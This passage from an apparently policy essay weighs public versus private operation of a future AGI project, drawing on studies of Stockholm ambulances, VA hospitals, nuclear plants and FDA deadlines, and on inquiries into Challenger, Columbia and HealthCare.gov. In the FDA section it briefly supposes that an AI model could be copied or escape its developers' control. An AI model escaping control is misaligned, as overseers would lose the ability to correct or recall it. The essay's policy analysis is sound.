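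The county could fine a provider for setting off too slowly, and it monitored how long ambulances took to arrive. Private crews set off 8 seconds sooner than public crews and reached patients 61 seconds sooner, an improvement of about 8% on both measures. But the fines did not depend on whether patients survived. The average death rate within three years was 31%, and patients who got a private ambulance were 0.42 percentage points more likely to die in that time. Since private crews served about 100,000 patients a year, this amounts to roughly 420 additional deaths for each year of service.

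The most likely explanation is that private crews missed serious illness. They recorded fewer heart and circulatory conditions and used vague diagnoses more often, but they recorded just as many cardiac arrests, which are hard to overlook. Public crews left 10% of patients at home, and private crews left 3.2 percentage points more. If these decisions explain the entire 0.26 percentage point increase in deaths within a year, about one in twelve of the additional patients left at home died within a year as a result (0.26 / 3.2 ≈ 8%).

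The contracts required a specialist nurse in every emergency ambulance, but they could not ensure that the nurse was rested or experienced. Staff turnover was about two-thirds higher at the private firms. Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate that private employees worked at least 17% more hours for about 10% more pay. Outsourcing saved the county up to €6.2 million a year, but the lost health was worth €10 million a year by the most cautious estimate.

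This is strong evidence about Stockholm, but it covers only one public provider and a few companies, so good management at the public provider could explain part of the result. Better contracts might help, and Tyrefors is leading a follow-up project, IFN's *Procure Better*, on whether stricter requirements in Stockholm can overcome the problem. A county can improve its ambulance contracts by studying past deaths, but a government hiring a company to build AGI would have no past catastrophes to learn from.

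### Veterans' hospitals

Ambulances can also affect which hospital a patient reaches. Older American veterans may use hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) or private hospitals paid by Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. Veterans who choose VA hospitals are sicker on average, according to NBER's *VA Hospital Care Improves Health and Lowers Cost* (2022), so comparing raw death rates would be unfair to the VA.

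Chan, Card and Taylor (2023), in *Is There a VA Advantage?*, avoided this problem by using the partly random choice of ambulance company after an emergency call. For veterans aged 65 and over, going to a VA hospital reduced deaths within 28 days by 4.5 percentage points, or 46%, which implies a fall from roughly 10% to 5%. It also reduced spending by 21%. McKnight's Senior Living reports that a related analysis of 583,248 veterans also found a substantially lower risk of death at VA hospitals.

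The 46% applies to veterans whose destination depended on the ambulance company, and the average benefit for all veterans may differ. *Outcomes of Veterans Treated in Veterans Affairs Hospitals vs Non–Veterans Affairs Hospitals* examined six conditions in veterans of all ages. Death rates at VA hospitals were lower for strokes and, among older patients, for heart failure, but not for the other four conditions. Costs were mostly higher, so the survival advantage is more convincing than the savings.

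Public ownership may not be the direct cause either. The VA integrates medical records, organizes its care around primary care and pays its doctors salaries, which removes the incentive to treat patients too much or too little. Chan and colleagues mention these features in a passage quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Study suggests veterans are more likely to survive after receiving emergency care* (2022). The salaries fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for flat pay when an important task is hard to measure. But a private hospital could also pay salaries, and a state laboratory could offer bonuses for speed.

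### Stronger and weaker profit motives

Some private owners pursue profit more urgently than others. Private equity funds buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and try to raise their value within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) covers about 12,400 American for-profit nursing homes. Private equity funds bought 1,674 of them between 2000 and 2017. The study compares two kinds of private owner, so it shows the effect of a stronger profit motive, not of a government takeover.

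A simple comparison of deaths among short-stay Medicare patients before and after the purchases suggests a rise of about 2%. But the nursing homes also began to take healthier patients, which hid some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using how far patients lived from the nearest facilities, since people tend to choose somewhere close, and estimated that deaths rose by 11%. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, while interest payments more than tripled. However, the funds did not choose homes at random, and some patients seem to have benefited slightly. Some smaller studies found little change in quality after similar purchases.

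Nuclear power gave a more reassuring result. Around 2000, public utilities, meaning companies whose prices a public commission regulates, sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies. This is therefore another comparison between two kinds of private incentive. Benson (2019) explains in *Unbundling the Atom* that a regulated monopoly may earn its profit on the capital it invests, whether or not it runs its plants efficiently. The new owners instead sold electricity at market prices and lost money whenever a reactor stopped. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor makes $20 on each megawatt-hour, a day's shutdown costs its owner $480,000.

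Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also generated more electricity. Hausman acknowledges that the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

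The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in this line of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant in data from before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019). They disagree about whether market incentives made the reactors safer, but neither side found that the incentives made them more dangerous.

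### What private owners neglect

| Setting | Who did better where rules, fines or revenue applied | Who did better on care left to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Air and water rules | Private owners | Not measured |
| Stockholm ambulances | Private companies | County-owned provider |
| Veterans' hospitals | VA, on spending in one of two studies | VA |
| Nursing homes | For-profit owners other than private equity | For-profit owners other than private equity |
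| Nuclear reactors | Owners selling at market prices, or no difference | Not measured |

The Stockholm results fit the ownership theory very closely. The air and water results favor private owners, but they are also compatible with the theory because a contract can cover written limits and required tests. However, the theory assumes that a government can enforce its written terms equally well against any operator, and Konisky and Teodoro give a reason to doubt this when the operator is a government agency.

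Other results fit the theory less well. In the theory, private provision is always cheaper, but Chan and colleagues found that the VA saved both lives and money. Nursing homes also received worse official ratings after private equity purchases, even though the ratings are published and cover known standards, possibly because patients rarely act on them and a poor rating therefore costs the owner little. Safety seems to depend on whether neglect costs the owner money, which a written standard alone doesn't guarantee.

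Swedish elderly care is the clearest exception to the claim that private owners neglect what contracts omit. Bergman and colleagues (2016) found in data from 1990 to 2009 that death rates fell where local governments opened the service to private providers, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. Their estimate combines the effects of private ownership and increased competition. Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that choice explains the contrast with Stockholm's ambulances, since families can avoid a bad nursing home but patients cannot choose their ambulance. People likewise cannot choose which AGI developer exposes them to catastrophic risk.

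If these patterns carried over, a state laboratory would be more likely than a company to miss a required test or file a report late. It would be less likely to save money by using tired or inexperienced testers, or to dismiss an ambiguous warning that no rule required it to investigate.

### From frequent harm to rare catastrophe

None of these studies measured catastrophes, which are so rare that statistics could hardly show which kind of ownership is safer. If 100 private plants each had a 2-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe every year, and 100 state-run plants each had half that chance, ten years of records would contain an average of two catastrophes at the private plants and one at the state-run plants. With numbers this small, the private plants would have the worse record only about 61% of the time. Otherwise the two groups would tie or the state-run plants would look more dangerous.

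Researchers therefore count smaller events and assume that these rise and fall with the risk of disaster, as Hausman openly does. The Stockholm ambulance results show that such a measure can mislead, because the companies with better response times had patients who died more often. Emergency shutdowns at reactors could mislead in the same way. They cost the owner money, so a profit-seeking company has good reason to prevent them. It has much less reason to prevent a disaster so large that the law limits its liability and others would bear most of the loss.

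Engineers can try to estimate the risk of disaster directly by listing possible accidents and giving each a probability. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* criticizes this method for predicting events poorly and underestimating small faults that cascade into large failures. The method would be even less reliable for AGI, because nobody has a reasonably complete list of the ways AGI could cause a disaster.

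The reasons for these results are a better guide to AGI than the percentages. A company's incentive to neglect care that nobody pays for should carry over to AGI, but the public advantage may not. Neither the VA nor Stockholm's county ambulances were trying to beat a foreign rival, so their staff could take extra time with a patient without political pressure to hurry. These studies also compare averages across many patients or facilities, while a country would probably have only one AGI project, which could be much better or worse than the average public agency.

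Hausman's result also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. She warns that it might not hold under weaker rules or for a plant close to permanent closure, because the owner of such a plant could decide that repairs are no longer worth the money. An AI company running out of cash or a state project facing cancellation could make the same decision about safety work.

The quality of inspection varies even in nuclear power. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that American plants far from a regional regulatory office tend to get less experienced inspectors. Doubling an inspector's experience raised the plant staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small and the measure of safety is indirect, but nuclear inspectors can draw on their profession's decades of practice. The first inspectors of an AGI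 project would have no such practice to draw on, and a remote, secret site would make it harder for them to gain experience.

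## Statistics: deadlines, district spending and program survival

The best statistical evidence of how deadlines that politicians care about affect careful work is the later safety record of drugs the FDA approved under such deadlines. Studies of elections, congressional districts and changes of government measure where public money goes and how long programs last, but not harm.

### Drug-review deadlines

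In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay for more reviewers and expect faster decisions. The FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications within 12 months, or six months for "priority" drugs that improve on existing treatments. After 1997, the standard limit fell to 10 months. Average review times dropped from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law requires the FDA to meet the limits, but the agency could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it misses too many.

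Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) show in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that FDA approvals clustered just before review deadlines. They tracked 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the approval rate had fallen almost twelvefold, probably because a late drug could no longer count toward the 90% target. Before the limit existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. For standard drugs, the peak in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the limit changed from twelve months to ten.

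Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn had already examined whether the rush made drugs less safe, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline, and 3% of other drugs, later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA's records were also missing many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 approved near a deadline, 15% had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

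The correction cut the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to three. The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs with problems near a deadline and 11 others. At the lower rate, about four of the 88 drugs near a deadline would have had problems, so the apparent effect of the deadline is roughly nine drugs in 13 years. With numbers this small, a few disputed warnings can change the result considerably.

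The 2012 study analyzed 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the drug's priority status and how many earlier drugs treated the same condition. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Both differences are statistically significant but very imprecise, with standard errors that imply ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

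Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, wrote one of the 2008 replies and co-wrote a further study in 2017. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, cite both as evidence that the original findings may not be robust. Better record-keeping also can't solve the problem that nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random. A drug with worrying trial results may take longer to review and so be approved close to its deadline. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs with similar recorded characteristics, but FDA reviewers may have known of differences that the data don't include. The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs, and they probably also made some approvals worse.

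The FDA settles the wording of a drug's label, including its warnings and safe doses, at the end of a review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, some staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications, and inspectors worried that labels were being rushed. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees less often after deadlines took effect. They had weaker evidence that drugs approved just before a deadline were the least likely to be reviewed by a committee.

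These findings suggest that the FDA can do careless work in the last month of a review even if fear of blame for bad drugs makes it demand too much evidence before approval. A missed deadline is visible immediately and may cost the agency money, whereas a dangerous side effect may take years to appear.

Deadline pressure would probably be stronger in an AGI project than at the FDA. The FDA aims to meet its review deadlines for 90% of applications, so it can let a difficult drug run late, but a project with one promised launch date has no such margin. A state laboratory would also be judging its own product, unlike the FDA, which reviews other people's. Late-stage work would again be the easiest to shorten, and for an AI model that includes the final safety tests, the outside reviews and the instructions on safe use.

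The deadlines also got new drugs to patients sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the total benefit may have exceeded the harm. But the FDA can withdraw a drug, while a government may be unable to recover an AI model that has been copied or has escaped its control.

### Deadlines without penalties

Cohen and colleagues found that regulators also hurry to meet dates even when there is no formal penalty for missing them. In data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of drug approvals came in December, more than twice the share of an average month. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. American approvals increased in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither holiday had this effect in countries that don't celebrate it.

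Official targets can't easily explain this pattern, because they differ from country to country and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful side effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. The difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance in the American data, but the European result is stronger. The reports increased further in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in December, as one would expect if a heavy workload made reviewers less careful.

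Cohen and colleagues tested two other explanations and found evidence against both. Drugs approved in December were not more novel, which suggests that regulators weren't saving their hardest cases for that month. Nor did drugs due for a decision in December cause more harm, as they should have if companies had timed applications to get a lax review. The evidence is limited because anyone can report a side effect without proving that the drug caused it. Popular drugs also attract more reports, but the American results held up after adjustment for how widely people used each drug.

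The possible harm is large. The American and European regulators together approve about 77 drugs each December, and drugs approved in other months average about 1,200 reports each. If the December drugs had 20% more reports than that, there would be about 18,500 extra reports and, since 7.6% of American reports involve a death, about 1,400 extra deaths per year. Other assumptions raise the estimate to 9,000 deaths. These estimates assume that the drug caused every reported death and leave out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

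Busy reviewers have a reason to approve drugs quickly rather than reject them quickly because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, politicians, journalists and the agencies themselves count approvals as output. Nobody can count the injuries that a rejection prevented, and the company whose drug is rejected will complain at once. A decision to stop training a model would likewise give the director of an AGI laboratory nothing to show Congress.

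One remedy they suggest is a "holding tank", in which drugs approved during a rush get a second review in early January before they go on sale. An AGI project could likewise keep a model in the laboratory for a few more weeks of review if it was approved near an important date. This would work only if the second reviewers were free to reject the model after the president had announced a success. It would also come too late for dangers that arise during training, before anyone decides on release.

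### Election-year budgets

Government spending and public debt rise around elections, while revenues and the budget balance fall. Philips (2016), in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, found this by combining 1,198 estimates from 88 studies published between 2000 and 2015. All the changes are statistically significant, but Philips describes them as small in practice.

An approaching election is therefore unlikely to change an AGI project's budget much through a general rise in public spending. But a small change in total spending can hide a large change in one program. The US government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, and one-tenth of one percent of that is $7 billion, which could pay for a very large training run but would be hard to detect in a study of total spending. Politicians can also time an announcement or a launch to suit an election without spending more, so budget studies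 can't show whether elections would rush an AGI project.

### Spending by district

Earmarks are funds that Congress directs to a named project or recipient. Between 2007 and 2010, senators on the Appropriations Committee got more than twice as much money from earmarks as other senators did. But *Cardinals or Clerics* (Berry and Fowler, 2015) found that senators who were about to join the committee already received almost as much as those on it. The committee seems to attract members who are good at getting money or whose states have greater needs, whereas political scientists long believed that members of Congress sought seats on powerful committees because the seats brought money home.

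Berry and Fowler then examined decades of federal spending, comparing funding changes for members who joined or left a committee with those for members whose assignments stayed the same. An ordinary seat had no detectable effect. Even a seat on the appropriations subcommittee for agriculture brought a member's constituents no extra agricultural money. Only the chairs and senior minority members of the appropriations subcommittees won significantly more money for their constituents, and it came only from programs their own subcommittee funds.

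Berry and Fowler (2016), in *Congressional committee membership is less important than previously thought*, explain that chairs matter because they can schedule or block hearings, direct most of the staff and decide which proposals the committee considers. Members also get better at moving their own bills through Congress when they become chairs. Other scholars, including Clemens and Crespin (2015) in *In Congress committees are still at the center of pork barrel politics*, still give committees a central role. But comparing the same member before and after joining a committee gives better evidence of a seat's effect than comparing members with non-members.

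The president's party also affects where federal money goes. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *The President and the Distribution of Federal Spending*, tracked where nearly every domestic program spent its money over 24 years. They compared each district or county with itself over time and found that it received roughly 4 to 5 percent more when its representative belonged to the president's party. This fits the president's role, since the White House proposes the budget and the president's appointees decide much of how agencies spend it. But the study covers domestic programs, so it is a weaker guide to an AGI project run by the Defense Department.

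Research funding is a closer comparison. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, awards grants through peer review, in which outside scientists score each proposal. *Political influence behind the veil of peer review* (Hegde, 2008) covers all NIH grants to 8,310 universities, companies and other recipients between 1984 and 2003. Each additional member from a state on the House subcommittee for the NIH budget was associated with 5.9% more funding for recipients in that state. The figure was 8.8% for state universities and 10.3% for small businesses.

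The subcommittee did this without openly naming recipients. In 20 years, the House reports contained no instructions to fund a particular institution, and the Senate reports contained only two. One favored Iowa State University while an Iowa senator chaired the Senate subcommittee, and the other favored West Virginia University while a West Virginia senator was its second most senior member. More often, the subcommittees used the reports to urge the NIH to support a disease or line of research, which could benefit laboratories in members' states or districts. These requests are not legally binding, but an agency that ignores them may be penalized in the next budget.

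Hegde attributes $0.9 billion of the $20 billion in outside grants in 2003, less than 5%, to the interests of House subcommittee members' constituents. Peer review still determined where most of the money went, but the political share went disproportionately to weak research. Recipients gained between 3.6% and 6.4% in fields where they had previously attracted little funding, and nothing in fields where they were strong. Lab Manager's *Politics Can Influence Who Receives Coveted NIH Research Grants* describes a related study by Hegde and David Mowery, which found that members of Congress had steered billions of dollars to their home states.

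Hegde's result is hard to reconcile with Berry and Fowler's finding that ordinary seats bring no extra money, since Hegde also followed the same recipients over time. The difference may arise because Berry and Fowler averaged across many programs, and the average could be near zero even if a few programs, perhaps including medical research, were exceptions. Congress gave the NIH about 8% more than the president requested on average, although it usually cut other agencies' requests, so members of Congress had unusually generous NIH funds to direct.

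An AGI project would probably resemble the NIH in its research grants and a military base in its data centers. Legislators could easily shift safety research grants by a few percent by praising a topic in which a local university specializes. If that sent money to weaker groups, some safety research would be worse, but Hegde measured funding, not the quality of the results. A data center is either in a district or outside it, so the histories of particular sites are better evidence of how politicians would choose its location.

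The finding about chairs may matter most because a few members who control the project's budget could demand jobs or contracts for their districts, and could also insist on a safety review before releasing the next year's money. The statistics show that chairs can redirect funds, but not whether they would use that power for safety.

### Survival after a change of power

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 federal organizations existing in 1923 were still there in 1973. The study encouraged the common assumption that government programs last forever, but its method misses every organization created after 1923 and closed before 1973.

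David Lewis filled that gap in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by tracking federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from the start. He found that 62 percent of them had ended, and that political turnover was a primary cause. An agency is more likely to be terminated when people who opposed its creation or dislike its work gain power. But agencies vary enormously in size, and the termination of a small advisory office is a poor guide to whether a national project with thousands of employees would survive.

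In *After Enactment* (2010), Berry, Burden and Howell studied every domestic federal program established between 1971 and 2003. They found that later Congresses often cut, reshape or end programs, and that a program becomes more vulnerable as the balance of parties shifts away from that of the Congress that created it.

Suppose an AGI project has a 3% chance of termination each year under the government that created it and a 6% chance under a hostile successor. These figures are invented to show how the risk builds up. The project would have an 89% chance of surviving its first four years. Its chance of surviving eight years would be 78% if its supporters stayed in power and 69% if opponents took over after the first four.

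The risk of cancellation could affect safety long before anyone ended the project. Managers who expect the next government to be hostile have little reason to start long safety studies, and they may prefer a quick demonstration that wins over the new president. Support from both parties would reduce this pressure, and the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project-like program to Congress was unanimous. But broad support would also make it harder for a new government to stop a project that had become dangerous.

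Neither study of program survival measures accidents, and ending a program can be good or bad for safety. A new government might close a reckless laboratory, or cut the testing division and keep the rest. It might also transfer the work to another agency, as governments often do when they abolish an organization. Even a complete closure would leave trained AI models behind, and another part of the government would have to guard or delete them after many of the people who understood them had left.

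## Cases: launch dates set by politics

Drug approvals bunch up before deadlines, but approval records can't show how a deadline changes what managers say and do. Official inquiries can, because investigators read emails and question witnesses. Inquiries into the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters and the failed opening of HealthCare.gov all examined how schedule pressure reached the people responsible for testing. Investigators mostly study failures, so the 2020 vaccine decision and a 2026 deadline for nuclear reactors are useful for comparison.

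### Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a joint of a booster rocket. President Ronald Reagan was due to give his State of the Union address that evening, and rumors spread that NASA had launched in freezing weather to suit the White House.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found no evidence for this. Everyone with a key role in the decision denied under oath that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch. Nobody had planned a live link between the crew and the speech, and NASA did not schedule such links in the first 48 hours of a flight.

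The pressure the commission did find had begun several years earlier. NASA had promoted the shuttle as a routine, economical way to reach space, which required frequent flights, and Reagan made the same goal national policy in 1982. In 1985 NASA flew nine missions, which strained its staff and equipment, yet it was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. To get Challenger ready, technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles. NASA also held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found O-ring damage.

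The day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature might be about 26°F at liftoff. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and that flight had the worst leak past a seal. Thiokol advised NASA to wait for warmer weather.

The Rogers Commission reconstructed the conference call that followed. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the advice, though he added that he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and that the shuttle might not be able to fly until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later the company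 recommended launching, over its engineers' objections. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to accommodate a major customer.

Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. That evening its managers thought they had to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. An AGI project could easily make the same mistake. Testers can rarely prove that a model will cause a disaster, and a director in a hurry might treat the lack of proof as permission to go ahead.

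Mulloy and his manager considered the dispute settled, so they didn't report it to the officials who made the final decision. The launch director testified after the disaster that he would have waited if he had known, though hindsight may have influenced his answer. Mulloy had also waived a formal launch restriction, imposed because of O-ring damage, six times in a row without his superiors and colleagues knowing.

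### Columbia

NASA planned to launch Node 2, the module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA had adopted the schedule in 2001 to regain the trust of the White House and Congress. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), NASA could have lost White House and congressional support for expanding the station if it missed the date. Employees associated the date with Sean O'Keefe, NASA's new administrator, who had proposed the station's management plan while working at the White House budget office.

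The date was realistic at first, and managers assumed they could move it if necessary. But after technical problems grounded the shuttles in mid-2002, NASA kept the date and squeezed the remaining flights closer together. The new schedule included four launches in five months, a rate of almost ten a year. NASA had managed nine in 1985, with more shuttles available and simpler missions.

Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. More than half of the slides in O'Keefe's monthly briefings were typically about how many spare days remained. To gain time, managers reduced testing of Node 2 and scheduled work over the holidays. Some flight controllers also missed their required recertification, and the board thought managers had either accepted this or been too busy to notice.

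In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam fell from a shuttle's fuel tank and hit a booster. NASA had classified all earlier known losses of foam from that part of the tank as "in-flight anomalies". This time managers chose a less serious category and set a deadline after the next launch for dealing with the problem. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's launch. A stricter classification might have delayed flights that NASA needed to complete before February 2004.

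Foam from the same area hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch on January 16, 2003. NASA staff made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to get them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, mostly asked how the strike might affect the next flight. In an email, she called the reasoning that had cleared an earlier flight "lousy", although she had not challenged it at the time. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

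The board concluded only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. Columbia was not flying to the station, and NASA had been getting used to foam strikes for years, so managers might have dismissed this one even without a deadline. The clearest sign of bad judgement came in December 2002, when managers told O'Keefe that Node 2 would probably launch one or two months late but kept the target, even though they were taking extra risks to meet it.

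Cowing's *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (2003) reports that Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the board, said every manager denied schedule pressure and every ordinary worker reported a lot of it. In SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference on the Space Shuttle Columbia* (2003), a reporter asked O'Keefe about his frequent references to the date, and he accepted responsibility for everything that happened at the agency. If managers don't notice the pressure they create, a president who asked whether an AGI project was rushing could get a sincere but wrong answer.

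### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required new health insurance marketplaces to be working by January 1, 2014, and the health department chose October 1, 2013 as the day people could start to enroll. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main public insurance programs, had to build a website for states that didn't create their own. The website had outages and malfunctions from the first day.

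The HHS Office of Inspector General (2016), the health department's internal watchdog, interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors. It found that CMS had received 18 detailed written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013, but that few people saw all of them. One consulting firm's highly critical reports went only to technical staff, while another firm's advice to appoint a single project leader went only to senior officials. The project's chief technical official said that technical staff did not know about the second firm's findings.

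In July 2013 the contractor delivered an early part of the site late and with 105 defects. This alarmed people across the agency, yet technical staff began to report less bad news to their leaders. They were very busy and saw little point in raising concerns because they expected to succeed anyway. Security testing was also behind schedule, and the agency's top security official later told Congress that leaders had not been properly briefed about it.

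Much of the silence at CMS came from optimism and overwork, although the theory of blame avoidance predicts that officials will hide bad news to protect themselves. Punishing concealment would do little about optimism or overwork. A laboratory could reduce the problem by having testers report directly to someone outside the project, so that warnings don't depend on a busy developer finding time to pass them on.

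CMS raised its technical staff on the project from 51 to 111 in August, postponed the Spanish version of the site and considered starting over. The official in charge had reminded everyone that the project was "the President's number one priority". The inspector general found that CMS never seriously considered a delay, but blamed the failure mainly on unclear leadership. A later launch date might therefore not have produced a much better site.

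The failure was embarrassing but fixable. Within two months the site could handle heavy use, and 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrollment period. CMS then began to postpone new features that weren't ready.

### COVID-19 vaccines

President Donald Trump said several times in 2020 that a COVID-19 vaccine might be ready before the election on November 3. The FDA was responsible for deciding whether to authorize one, and it wanted developers to follow at least half of the volunteers in each main trial for two months after their last dose. That period would cover the six weeks or so in which serious side effects of vaccines usually appear.

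Pfizer's main trial began on July 27, with two doses three weeks apart. Even its first volunteers could not complete two months of follow-up before mid-October, and most had joined much later. The rule therefore made authorization before the election practically impossible.

Trump called the plan political in September and said the White House might not approve it. The White House then held up the guidance. On October 6 the FDA published the two-month standard in papers for a meeting of its outside advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day. Trump called it a "political hit job" on Twitter.

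Pfizer announced strong results on November 9, applied on November 20 with the required safety data, and received authorization on December 11. That day, newspapers reported that the White House chief of staff had told Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, to authorize the vaccine by evening or resign. Hahn disputed the account. The vaccine had already met the standard and the advisers had voted for it, so any threat could have changed the timing by only a few hours.

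Nine vaccine makers helped the FDA by publicly promising in September not to seek authorization until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. They had a commercial reason, because people who distrusted the vaccine would refuse it. Peter Marks, the FDA official in charge of vaccines, had said he would resign rather than let an unproven one be authorized.

The FDA had been less careful that August. On the eve of the Republican convention, it authorized the use of blood plasma from recovered patients, and Hahn overstated the benefit and later apologized. The commissioner and the election were the same, but the agency had not publicly committed to a comparable standard for plasma.

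Waiting for the vaccine data also had a downside, since more than a thousand Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 by mid-November. Pfizer had dropped a planned early analysis after talks with the FDA, and might otherwise have had results before the election. But few doses existed then, and a rushed authorization could have discouraged people from getting vaccinated.

### Three reactors by July 4, 2026

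In May 2025 Trump ordered Energy Secretary Chris Wright to have three advanced reactors reach criticality by July 4, 2026, the country's 250th anniversary, according to *Nuclear developers hit Trump’s July 4 deadline* (Patteson, 2026). The Department of Energy (2026) describes the order slightly differently, as a requirement to authorize three reactors "with the goal of" criticality by that date. By the department's account, Wright could have missed the date without disobeying the president.

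A reactor reaches criticality when its chain reaction sustains itself. Two reactors did so earlier in June, and a third, Unity, followed on June 30. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026) also reported in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* that the administration had met its "self-set" goal. The Department of Energy (2026) then announced that a fourth reactor, Aalo Atomics', had reached criticality on July 4 itself. Aalo's president said the company had gone from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months.

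All four were zero-power tests, in which the chain reaction produces almost no heat. Such a test shows that the fuel and its arrangement work, but not that the cooling system can cope with full power. It also produces very little radioactive waste that could escape in an accident. The companies therefore met the date with a much smaller and safer step than generating electricity.

The safety rules changed as well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally licenses commercial reactors, but these developers used the Energy Department's own authorization, so the department that wanted to meet the date also approved the designs. National Public Radio reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety and security orders for the program and shared them with the companies before the public saw them. The new orders cut hundreds of pages, loosened protections for groundwater,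 and dropped the principle that radiation exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable.

Critics such as Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said the changes dismantled rules that had prevented serious accidents. The department replied that it was removing unnecessary regulation without compromising safety. After the tests, it called the new authorization route "a shining example" of how regulatory reform can speed up innovation. The head of the company behind Unity credited the department with "safety, quality, and speed".

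Four successful tests at zero power can't settle this disagreement, because they would have looked the same even if the new rules had doubled the risk of a serious accident at full power from 1 in 10,000 a year to 2 in 10,000. The rules could also affect safety long after the anniversary if the department keeps using them for larger or more powerful reactors.

### When a date overrode safety

| Case | Who set the date | Who could refuse | How far warnings traveled | What delay would have cost |
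|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | NASA, to keep up a promised flight rate | Thiokol and NASA's launch officials | To the booster project's managers, but not the final decision-makers | A later flight and more doubt about the flight rate |
| Columbia | NASA, to satisfy the White House and Congress | NASA's managers and administrator | Managers knew of the foam strike but dismissed it | Political support for the space station |
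| HealthCare.gov | The health department, under a deadline in law | CMS, the health secretary or the White House | To senior officials, but in fragments | A late start for the president's main domestic program |
| Vaccines | No formal date, but the president wanted one before the election | The FDA, or companies by not applying | To outside advisers and the public | Possibly more deaths, and the president's anger |
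| Reactors | The president | The energy secretary or the developers | Not publicly known | A missed anniversary |

The president intervened most openly in the vaccine case, where the safety rule survived. The Rogers Commission found no such intervention before the Challenger launch. A ban on calls from the White House in the days before a launch would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. NASA's managers were trying to keep promises the agency had made years earlier to win money and support, and an AGI project would probably make similar promises to get its first budget.

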